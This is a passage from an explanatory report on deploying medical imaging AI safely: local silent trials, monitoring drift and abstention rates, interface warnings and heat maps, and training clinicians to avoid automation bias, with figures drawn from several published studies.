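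A programme run by the Temple University health system in the United States had similar difficulty getting usable photographs of the retina outside eye clinics, according to The Hospitalist, a medical publication. One suggestion was to replace manual cameras with robotic ones. In such cases, better cameras or a darker room would help more than a better detector, because they make the photograph usable, so the patient doesn't have to go elsewhere.

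### Trial runs and local tests

A hospital can find out much of this before any patient depends on the model. In a silent trial, the model runs on real patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its answers. Staff later compare the answers with the final diagnoses. In a 2021 letter, Finlayson and colleagues suggest such trials whenever a hospital brings a model into a new setting. In Thailand, a silent trial of a few weeks would have shown what share of photographs the system rejected, but not the wasted journeys that followed.

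Published results are a poor substitute for testing an algorithm locally. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately* describes algorithms that were almost 10% less accurate when researchers tried them at other sites. In Boston, the algorithms were also more accurate for white patients than for Black patients.

Local tests take a long time when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 films include about ten sick patients. If the model finds nine of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to over 99%. If it finds 90 of 100 sick patients in 10,000 films, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%. A general hospital that sees few infants could therefore finish a silent trial with reassuring results and still know almost nothing about how the model performs on infants.

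### Watching for change

A silent trial can't show how a scanner bought next year will affect results, so someone has to keep checking the AI's performance after the trial. Kelly recommends tracking the abstention rate as well as accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires true diagnoses, which may take weeks to arrive and for some patients never do, but a hospital can count abstentions the same day without knowing who was ill.

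A detector that is nearly useless for single patients can be very good at detecting a change that affects many scans. Suppose it refuses 5% of familiar scans and 10% of scans from a new scanner, much like the skin-lesion detector. A single refusal is weak evidence that a scan is unfamiliar. But if the hospital switches entirely to the new scanner, refusals rise from about 50 per 1,000 scans to about 100. Chance alone would usually move the figure by only about seven, so staff would notice the change within the first thousand scans and could look for the cause. This would not work for the infant, because one unusual film among a thousand has no visible effect on the refusal rate.

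Kelly also says that the developer should supply the evidence, and that the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer should verify it every year, after each model update and whenever the mix of patients changes. If the figures drift materially from those at installation, the options include retraining the model, narrowing its stated use and suspending it. Kelly concedes that many of these measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital has to decide how much drift to accept.

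### Dividing the work

Finlayson and colleagues provide a checklist of 14 questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. For each question, they list tasks for a governance committee and for the clinicians who use the model. The table summarises five of the questions.

| Possible change | Governance committee | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| New scanners or other devices | Compare the devices in use with those the model expects | Report changes in how staff collect data |
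| New record software | Check that each variable keeps its meaning, then monitor inputs and outputs | Report models that begin to behave differently |
| Different patients | Track who the patients are and find groups with poorer accuracy | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees |
| Disease more or less common | Monitor diagnoses, accuracy and calibration | Report models that begin to over- or underestimate risk |
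| Users changed by the AI | Teach staff how not to use the model, and monitor over- and under-reliance | Know the intended use and stay alert to bias |

The committee's work is suited to finding mismatches that no clinician could see in a single patient, such as a change in how common pneumonia is. A committee also has the authority to switch off a model, as the Michigan committee did with its sepsis alerts.

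The measures in the right-hand column still depend on clinicians noticing problems. The letter recommends that clinicians watch for predictions that don't fit their own judgement and often consider whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. It also recommends that committees make reporting easy and tell each clinician what came of a report, presumably because people stop reporting when nothing seems to happen. The recommendations come from eight experts, and the letter does not test whether hospitals that follow them have fewer errors.

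The checklist could fail in a case like the infant's. Clinicians are supposed to report patients who differ from those their service commonly sees, but staff on a children's ward see infants every day. The girl would not have seemed unusual to them, because she was unusual only compared with the adults in the training data. The committee could have caught the mismatch by comparing the ward's patients with those in the model's documentation before anyone switched the program on. Finlayson and colleagues expected most models to have this information in a publication or information sheet. For the many devices whose labels don't mention age, the committee would first have to get it from the manufacturer.

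## Interfaces that warn or explain

The software could show its answer for an infant's film with a warning that it was trained only on adults, instead of refusing the film. The doctor would keep whatever help the answer offers, and nobody would have to send the patient to another clinic. But a warning works only if the doctor understands it and acts on it. Other designs show the reasons for an answer, or hide the answer until the doctor has made her own judgement.

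### A warning on children's films

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed such a warning to four radiologists and four other physicians. The participants looked at mock-ups of a program that detects pneumonia and thought aloud as they decided whether each patient had it. Each of the 26 chest X-rays came with the model's prediction and its confidence, from 50% (completely unsure) to 100%, and with a heat map if the model predicted pneumonia.

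The researchers designed four alerts: one for a film unlike the training data, one for a heat map that highlighted an area outside the lungs, and one each for unusually high and low confidence. For the unfamiliar films, they chose X-rays that looked like children's and had large black borders. Each participant saw four of these films, two with the alert, which consisted of a short phrase and a red box. A longer version added typical training films for comparison, but participants generally found it unhelpful.

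All four non-radiologists wanted the unfamiliar-input alert in any similar system they used, and three thought it had improved how they used the AI. Only one radiologist wanted it. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable. If so, the alert appeals most to the doctors least able to spot a mismatch on the film.

The three participants who knew most about AI gave the alert the highest ratings. One of them reasoned that the model had clearly not seen many children, so its answer deserved less confidence. Among the other participants, one had to read the alert several times to understand it, another complained that the AI was "making an excuse for itself", and a third said that the confidence figure told them everything they needed to know. That last belief is dangerous because a model can be highly confident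 about an unfamiliar film. With only eight participants, the link between knowledge of AI and higher ratings could be chance, but a short warning may mainly help people who already know why unfamiliar films cause problems.

Four participants said the alert led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. The study didn't measure whether this made them more accurate, and it would have been a poor test of that. The researchers took the films from the collection the model was trained on, so the "unfamiliar" films were probably in its training data. They chose the films by hand instead of using a detector. For one film, they also changed the model's correct answer, given with 73% confidence, to a wrong one with 60% confidence, because they needed more errors. The model's answer on all four children's films was "no pneumonia", so no participant had to decide whether to reject a false finding like the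 infant's.

### Flagging unusual confidence

In a follow-up experiment with 33 radiologists, Radensky and colleagues tested only the alerts for high and low confidence, because radiologists had liked these best and the other two seemed to need a lot of redesign. The researchers therefore did not test whether the unfamiliar-input alert makes doctors more accurate.

Each radiologist read nine films with an AI assistant that gave alerts and nine with one that didn't. They rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's answer. Each set of nine included two films on which the AI's confidence was very high (96% or 99%) and two on which it was very low (51% or 56%). The AI was right about one film in each pair. The researchers measured how far the alerts moved radiologists towards the correct answer.

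The alerts made no significant difference, whether confidence was high or low and whether the AI was right or wrong. After correction for four tests, the p-values ranged from 0.69 to 1.0, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Radiologists were also about equally willing to use the two assistants, with a median rating of 4 out of 7 for the one with alerts and 3 for the one without.

Radensky and colleagues offer several explanations. An alert adds little to a figure of 99%, which is obviously high. The alerts were also less prominent than those in the earlier study. The films were probably easy, because the researchers had kept only those on which five expert radiologists agreed. On average, participants correctly read seven of the eight high- and low-confidence films before seeing the AI's answer.

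The test statistics support this last explanation. The test excludes anyone who changed their answers by the same amount with and without an alert. The statistics are so small that, in each of the four comparisons, fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists could have changed their answers by different amounts. Most of the radiologists probably had no reason to change an answer that was already right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about doctors who are unsure of their reading, as a non-specialist looking at an infant's film would be.

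Seven of the eight participants in the earlier study wanted the high-confidence alert, although one worried that it was "almost biasing me". Its popularity is a reason for caution. If a designer had counted 88% as unusually high confidence, the infant's X-ray would have carried a green box supporting a diagnosis of pneumonia, which she didn't have.

### A score for unfamiliarity

An interface can also show a detector's result as a number. Park and colleagues converted their detector's output into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an input resembled the training data, with the scale set so that 95% of familiar inputs scored at least 90. They called it a "confidence score", but a model can be unsure about an input that closely resembles its training data.

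The researchers tested it in an online survey of 192 people. They chose laypeople because they were mainly interested in health apps that patients use themselves. Participants saw made-up results for skin photographs, lung sounds and motion recordings, half of them with a score. The researchers told participants that every model was 90% accurate. For each result, participants said how much they trusted it and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

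People trusted a result more when it came with a high score and less when it came with a low one. Their willingness to act on the result changed in the same way, but by less. Participants also seem to have learned something about the models from the scores. When they later had to pick from five examples the inputs that would score highly, their choices overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 0.75 for images and about 0.65 for sounds and motion, where 1 is a perfect match.

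High scores affected trust more than low ones, which is worrying because the detector gives high scores to many inputs that should score low. Based on the detector's results in the same study, about 90% of the images from the other skin collection would have scored 90 or more, although the skin model was right on only 74% of that collection. About 54% of the recordings from the new stethoscope would also have scored that high, and the lung-sound model was wrong on nearly all of those, so users would have been better off without the score for them.

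Park and colleagues tested whether people's trust followed the score, not whether they made better decisions. The participants also knew that the data weren't their own and that nothing depended on their answers. A clinician might respond differently, particularly one who can judge the image without help.

### Describing the training data

A designer could describe the training data and let users decide whether it fits the case. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) reports a test of this approach with 175 adults on two non-medical tasks. Participants had to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and decide which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Four short videos described how the model worked, its training data, its accuracy on that type of picture, and the probabilities or head counts it had produced for the picture in question.

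Knowing what data the model was trained on should have been useful in the crowd task, because the model had learned from one collection of photographs and three of the four test sets came from elsewhere. Its accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% across the four sets.

Yet people who had to watch all the videos followed the model's advice more often than people who saw only the advice, by 8 percentage points in the crowd task and by 4 in the animal task, though the difference in the animal task was not significant. When the advice was wrong, the videos didn't help them reject it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 36 points in both tasks, from 71% to 35% for crowds and from 58% to 22% for animals. People who watched the video about the training data were also more likely to follow wrong advice on normal-looking pictures. Some of them had chosen to watch it, so they may have differed from the rest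 in other ways.

Suresh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even fake information about a system made people agree with the system more. People may take any detailed description as a sign that a system is well made. A disclosure label could have the same effect on a doctor who doesn't know how to use the facts on it.

Participants rejected wrong advice more often when something looked odd. The researchers called wrong advice "abnormal" if the picture was dark or blurry, or if the model gave both animals low and nearly equal probabilities. People rejected 28% of the abnormal advice about animals, compared with 15% of the other wrong advice. For advice about crowds, the figures were 41% and 30%. They still followed most of the abnormal advice, and the videos didn't change this overall.

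The average may hide opposite effects. In the animal task, people with more mathematical knowledge tended to reject abnormal advice more often after watching the video about the model's probabilities, while those with less knowledge tended to reject it less often. Few of the differences within groups were statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the same display could help one user and mislead another. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to study the videos closely.

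### Heat maps from biased models

An explanation of a particular answer is supposed to let the user see a mistake directly. American regulators have encouraged developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large test of this idea in the medical journal *JAMA*. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study.

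Researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two patients without AI, six with it, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's answers and 231 to see the answers alone.

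Some of the models were biased on purpose. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones rather than lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI's help.

| AI model | Answer alone | Answer with heat map |
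|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered at most about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's answer, but not what the model detected there or why it mattered. To recognise that the model was biased, a clinician had to see a highlighted collarbone and realise that the answer wasn't based on the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the maps obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased answers.

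The physicians in Radensky's first study did better with odd heat maps. They commonly dismissed a map that highlighted an area outside the lungs, with or without an alert, and one said that a map of the neck and head "literally makes no sense". They all read chest X-rays regularly, and thinking aloud in front of a researcher probably made them look more carefully than someone filling in a web survey. Jabbour's participants were hospital clinicians who treat patients, and specialists in reading X-rays might have understood the maps better.

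The infant's film would be a harder case than those in either study. The thymus lies in the chest, where a doctor might expect to see pneumonia, so a heat map highlighting it would look reasonable. A doctor who didn't recognise the thymus might be reassured that the program had based its result on the right area.

### Reading too much into explanations

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) suggests that people fill in what an explanation leaves out. The researchers interviewed nine people about an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When asked about something it didn't show, they often invented a plausible answer without noticing that the information was missing. For example, some took a curve showing how the score would change with one factor as proof of how important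 that factor was.

Giving people more explanations of an AI's decisions didn't reliably stop them from drawing conclusions the explanations didn't support. Researchers then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation can't establish before offering one that answers the question. In an online study of 316 people, this made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The participants were laypeople judging credit decisions, but a doctor could make the same kind of mistake by taking a heat map as evidence that the model had learned from similar patients.

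Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. On their own, participants were off by an average of 23.5 days. With the model's estimate, the error fell to 15.7 days. The researchers then added an explanation that matched parts of the scan with parts of images from the training data, much as a clinician might compare a fetus to a 30-week one she has seen before. Participants' confidence in their estimates rose significantly, but their error fell only slightly, to 14.3 days, and that change was not significant.

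Individual participants varied widely around the averages. After seeing the explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience and their opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. The participants also had not trained to estimate age from a scan by eye, so they may have relied on the model more than they would in their ordinary work.

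Heat maps added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in a study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. Some studies do report a clear benefit from explanations, but they don't always test wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it can't show whether explanations help people notice errors.

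Written explanations from language models have produced a more encouraging result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The other three groups received help from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

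Part of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the patients when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. Among patients for whom every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. That comparison left out many of the patients for whom the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

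When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses gave that same diagnosis 63–80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. The figure was 25–31% with a bare diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising because doctors learn to consider several possibilities so that they don't settle on one too soon, and a list looks like a good way to encourage this. The percentages come from four to seven patients per format, and the set of patients differed between formats, so the gap may partly reflect which errors GPT-4 happened to make.

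### Judging before seeing the answer

A designer can also hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded a judgement. Researchers call features like this, which make users stop and think, "cognitive forcing". *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface included such a feature.

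Kraft and colleagues tested the timing of AI assistance and the effect of explanations with eight professionals who look for brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. Sometimes the AI marked likely awakenings from the start, and sometimes only after the professionals had finished their own scoring, as a check. In some conditions it also explained its choices. When the AI was used as a check, professionals who saw its explanations scored about 30% higher on finding individual awakenings than those who saw only its answers. Using the AI as a check also made their total counts more accurate.

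However, the researchers judged these results against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Anyone who moved towards the AI's answers would tend to score better, so the results don't show whether judging first helps clinicians reject its wrong answers. Judging first also took longer, and most participants preferred having the AI's help from the start.

In a study by Baltay and colleagues, students reading knee X-rays sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's, even though they had committed to their own first. They corrected wrong diagnoses more often than they abandoned right ones.

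Recording a first judgement does have other uses. It lets a hospital see which errors came from the AI, and the experiments with mock jurors suggest that it may protect doctors in court.

The design depends on the clinician's first judgement being sound. A paediatric radiologist who has already identified the thymus would be well placed to reject the program's 88% figure. For a junior doctor who has just written "pneumonia", judging first could be harmful unless the interface also warned that the program was trained only on adults.

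### Too many warnings

Doctors who see frequent warnings that turn out not to matter may start to ignore them all, which is known as alert fatigue. Radensky's first study couldn't test for this because it lasted under an hour and 16 of its 26 films had something unusual about them, a proportion the researchers admit is unrealistically high.

In the example of 1,000 scans, a detector that catches half of the unfamiliar ones raises 59 alarms, 49 of them on familiar scans. Suppose the doctor sees these alarms as warnings, instead of the model refusing to give a result, and the model's error rates are still 26% on unfamiliar scans and 8% on familiar ones. If, within each group, the detector is no more likely to flag the scans that the model gets wrong, the model will be wrong on about 11% of the scans with a warning and 8% of those without.

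A doctor who reads 30 scans a day, five days a week, would see about nine warnings a week, and the model's answer would be right on eight of those nine scans. She could easily conclude that the warnings were pointless, and she would be largely right. The warnings would be more useful if the model failed on nearly every unfamiliar scan, as the lung-sound model did with the new stethoscope, because it would then be wrong on about 23% of the scans with a warning.

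A warning based on the patient's recorded age avoids these false alarms, because it appears only on children's films. On a children's ward, though, it would appear on every film, so staff would learn nothing from it about any particular child and would soon stop reading it. The hospital would do better to decide once whether to run the program on that ward at all.

### When no warning appears

A missing warning can mislead too. The FDA reminded doctors that an unflagged brain scan doesn't rule out a blocked artery, and the clinicians in the experiment by Levy and colleagues missed more of the terms that the software had left blank. A doctor used to seeing warnings on films the model wasn't trained for could likewise assume that the model can handle an unmarked film.

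How much reassurance she should take from the lack of a warning depends on the detector. Suppose she suspects that a scan is unlike the training data and puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. No warning appears. The likelihood ratio is

P(no warning given unfamiliar) / P(no warning given familiar).

If the detector catches every unfamiliar scan of this kind, the ratio is zero and the chance falls from 50% to zero. If it catches half, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.95 and the chance falls to 34%. If it catches a tenth, as the skin-lesion detector did with the other collection, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.95 and the chance falls only to 49%. The screen looks the same in all three cases, even though she has learned almost nothing in the last one.

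One of Radensky's participants showed how this misplaced trust might develop. An alert about an odd heat map raised the physician's confidence in the AI because it showed that the system could recognise a poor result. That inference is fair for the film with the alert, but it would justify trusting the AI on films without alerts only if the system caught most of its poor results.

None of the clinician experiments described here paired a working detector with patients who were truly unlike the training data, so they can't show how often doctors would ignore a correct warning or be misled when the detector fails to give one. A trial could measure both by including unfamiliar films that the detector flags and others that it misses.

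Designers could also show what the software has and hasn't checked. Text beside the answer might read "Age: within approved range. Scanner: not checked. Diseases outside the list of ten: not checked." Xuan and colleagues found that laypeople drew fewer unsupported conclusions when a system's explanations came with a statement of their limits, and clinicians might too if warnings did the same. For the four-month-old girl, the first line would have read "Age: outside approved range", but the doctor would still have had to decide what to do about the 88%.

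## Training clinicians

A doctor who sees the warning "Age: outside approved range" beside a result of 88% still needs to know why a patient's age matters to a program that analyzes X-rays. Hospitals can teach this through training in AI literacy, which covers how AI systems in general work and fail, or through onboarding, which covers the strengths, limits and typical errors of one tool before the clinician starts to use it.

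A literacy course can teach doctors about statistics, for example that a published accuracy applies only to patients like those in the test. Because it doesn't cover specific products, doctors would have to learn from onboarding that Lunit's program mistakes the thymus for pneumonia. Onboarding also helps them predict how that model will behave, but much of what they learn becomes useless when the hospital buys another product.

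### What pathologists wanted to know first

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know about the model as a whole, as well as the reasons for a particular answer. They asked about its known strengths and limits, its point of view, and what its developers had designed it to do best.

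The pathologists were comparing the model's point of view with a colleague's second opinion. They know their colleagues' standards and how well those fit their own habits, so they can allow for a colleague who grades borderline tumours severely. A model that learned from one group of doctors' labels will tend to reproduce that group's standards, so users can make the same allowance. They should also expect more false alarms if the developers wanted the model to miss as few cancers as possible.

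Some of the same researchers later wrote training materials for an AI assistant that helps grade prostate cancer. Their case study, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, reports that writing the materials changed the team's understanding of what users needed. When developers have to explain a tool's limits to pathologists, they may discover that nobody has measured those limits.

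There is still little research on how to first introduce clinicians to an AI system. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) thought researchers still didn't understand how to present such a system to people without a technical background, so they interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*.

### Teaching with selected cases

Clinicians may read a list of an AI's limits once and forget it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose a short course of practice cases instead. The cases show learners where the AI is more accurate than they are and where it is less accurate.

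The researchers choose the cases using a simple model of how people learn. A simulated learner compares each new case with the ones from the course. It applies the lessons of any that are similar enough, giving more weight to closer matches, and falls back on old habits if none are.

The software tries each available case as a possible lesson, varying how widely the lesson applies, and keeps the combination of case and range that most reduces the learner's errors. It chooses each further lesson the same way until the course is full. In the strictest version, all the cases a lesson applies to must call for the same action, either relying on the AI or not.

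Choosing lessons one at a time may not give the best possible course, but the researchers prove a limit on how much worse it can be:

errors after the chosen course ≤ 0.63 × errors after the best course + 0.37 × errors with no course.

Suppose a learner would make 30 errors per 100 cases with no course and 10 after the best possible course. After the course the software chooses, the learner would make at most about 17. This limit is proven only for people who learn as the simulated learner does, and only for errors on the cases from which the software chose the lessons.

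Each lesson has four steps:

1. The learner decides on the case, with the option of letting the AI answer.
2. The learner finds out the right answer, the AI's answer and whether relying on the AI was the better choice.
3. The software shows two contrasting cases near the edge of the region, one where the lesson applies and one where it doesn't, along with features that are typical of the region.
4. The learner writes a rule that describes the region and what to do there.

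A lesson on Lunit's program might start with an infant's chest X-ray that the program labels "consolidation." The doctor would decide whether to accept that reading and then learn that the shadow was a thymus. Next she would see another infant's X-ray that the program misread and a ten-year-old's that it read correctly. She might then write, "Don't trust consolidation in the upper middle of the chest in children under two."

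### What the lessons achieved

The researchers tested the method on 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about short passages of text. A simulated AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 took nine lessons, each on a different topic. A second group of 50 took lessons of another kind, and a third took none. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback, and the AI was wrong on eight.

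The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. The nine lessons made almost no difference overall. Workers who took them averaged 58.2, and those who didn't averaged 57.6. The taught group did better on questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6, compared with 57.6), but worse on questions they handed to the AI (50.7, compared with 57.8), because they relied on it more often when it was wrong.

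The comparison was somewhat biased against the lessons, because the taught workers had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it, while the untaught workers could see it first. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that some people pressed the AI button only because the AI's answer matched their own and pressing was quicker than selecting the text.

The researchers read the rules that the 50 taught workers had written and found that 25 had correctly identified the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Fourteen wrote rules about the wrong feature or of the wrong breadth, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5, although more careful workers may have both written better rules and given better answers. Even workers with accurate rules often didn't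 follow them.

The results most relevant to unfamiliar patients are for the two topics that the nine lessons left out. On these, taught workers scored 70.9 and untaught workers 72.9, each with a margin of error of more than ten points. So there was no sign that learning where the AI failed on nine topics helped people judge it on the other two. If clinicians learn in the same way, a course on how the AI misreads monitor leads and nipple shadows won't help them judge its reading of a thymus.

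The method also works much better when the teaching software has information about where the learner goes wrong. In simulations, learners who took no lessons were 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. After 30 lessons, the gap was 6.4 points if the software was given the learners' weaknesses in advance, but 15.1 points if it had no information about them and they also learned imperfectly. A hospital would therefore need records of its clinicians' unaided errors, as well as the model's errors, to design a good course.

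### Describing the regions in words

Half of the workers had failed to work out the rules for themselves, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues built a version that supplies them (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). They tested it by asking people whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light.

The researchers first recorded how 25 people did the task alone and then with the AI. Software grouped similar photographs and looked for groups in which people's habit of trusting or ignoring the AI hurt their performance the most. A language model then used captions from inside and outside each group to describe what set the group apart.

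The first description of a group could be poor. In one example, the photographs showed empty highways at night, but the description didn't say the highways were empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. To correct this, the software found two counterexamples, a photograph outside the group that fitted the description well and one inside it that fitted badly, and the language model revised the wording. After two rounds, the description specified an "uncongested highway during the night".

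Learners first read a one-page card that gave the overall accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%). They also learned from it that the AI received a blurry image and had been trained on photographs from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The card also listed accuracy for particular kinds of image, such as 90% for those with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. In each lesson, learners judged a photograph, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of the group of images it belonged to. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

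This onboarding made people working with the AI 5.2% more accurate than people who had none. It had no effect in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. When the researchers skipped the onboarding and only displayed advice about whether to rely on the AI, people did worse. The results of the two tasks may have differed because the number of traffic lights predicts the image model's errors well, while a question's subject is a poor guide to whether a language model will get it right.

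David Sontag, who worked on both studies, imagines that doctors will have to do similar training before they make treatment decisions with AI, according to Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*. But the participants in both studies were crowd workers, not doctors.

The method can also miss unusual patients. It needs cases with known answers that the AI didn't train on, and in the researchers' tests each group had to contain at least 1% of those cases. With that setting, a hospital where infants make up 0.5% of chest films would get no lesson about infants. A children's hospital would have enough films for a lesson, but it could also use them to decide whether to run the program on infants at all. Case-based lessons are probably most useful for weaknesses that no simple rule can exclude, such as mistaking monitor leads for disease.

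The card can help with patients on whom nobody has tested the AI. A driver in rural Norway who reads that the training photographs came from New York and San Francisco has reason to doubt the system without being taught why. But having the facts doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use the AI well. The radiologists in the Stanford experiment had a thorough introduction to CheXpert, and most still used its evidence incorrectly.

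### A syllabus for radiology

Literacy courses need to give clinicians enough background to understand such a card. The 2025 syllabus by Kitamura and colleagues sets out what they should learn and has separate lists for users, buyers, developers and the doctors who advise developers. It comes from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

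The syllabus says users should learn that a model produces answers typical of its training data, so it will repeat biases in those data and may respond unexpectedly to inputs that differ "dramatically" from them. Such differences can arise when patients, scanners or imaging protocols change. The syllabus also says users should know that heat maps may be less reliable than explanations from models designed to be explainable, and that AI can fail in "distinctly non-human" ways.

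The word "dramatically" could mislead a beginner, so a course should add that small differences, such as those between two scanners, can matter too.

The syllabus rightly treats intended use as a separate point. One of the most practical recommendations is that users have someone to contact if a model's performance suddenly gets worse, since a radiologist can follow this recommendation without understanding why the model changed.

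Kitamura and colleagues list competencies but deliberately leave the teaching methods to others, so we can't tell from their syllabus whether a radiologist who has mastered it will use AI more safely.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Several randomised trials have tested physicians who had taken an AI course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

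Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those, the adjusted gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

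Physicians were still far from immune to automation bias after 20 hours of training, a result that is often relevant to claims that training solves the problem. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), the aim was to measure automation bias, not the value of a course.

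Two other trials of AI-trained physicians have the same gap. The table shows what each trial varied.

| Physicians, all trained | Difference between the groups | Diagnostic reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | With or without a language model | 71.4% with, 42.6% without |
| 44 | Sound advice, or errors in three of six cases | 84.9% sound, 73.3% with errors |
| 72 | Errors in three of six cases, with or without accuracy cues | 7.6 points higher with cues |

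The first row comes from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan. Using the model raised physicians' scores by nearly 29 points, whereas access to GPT-4 barely raised scores in the American trial in Sánchez's review. Training may not explain this difference, because the trials differed in their doctors and in much else. The Pakistani physicians without the model scored 42.6%, which left far more room for improvement. Even with the model, physicians scored 11.5 points below the model alone, so some of them must have rejected or overlooked good advice.

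The third row comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which physicians used ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them saw two cues with its advice: the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating of its advice on that particular case. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families, shown as a number and a traffic light.

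The cues helped even though the physicians had already taken an AI course, which suggests that a course and an interface can work together. The trial can't show which cue helped. The traffic light may also fail on an unusual patient, since three models trained on much the same material could all miss the same rare disease and produce a green light.

Medical training may protect clinicians better than AI training does. In the breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents' odds of making an error were about a tenth of early-stage residents'. The researchers want this confirmed in a larger group, and they could not assign experience at random. Hospitals can't train every ward doctor as a paediatric radiologist, but they could include a few normal infants' films in a course on chest X-ray AI.

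### Practising on failures

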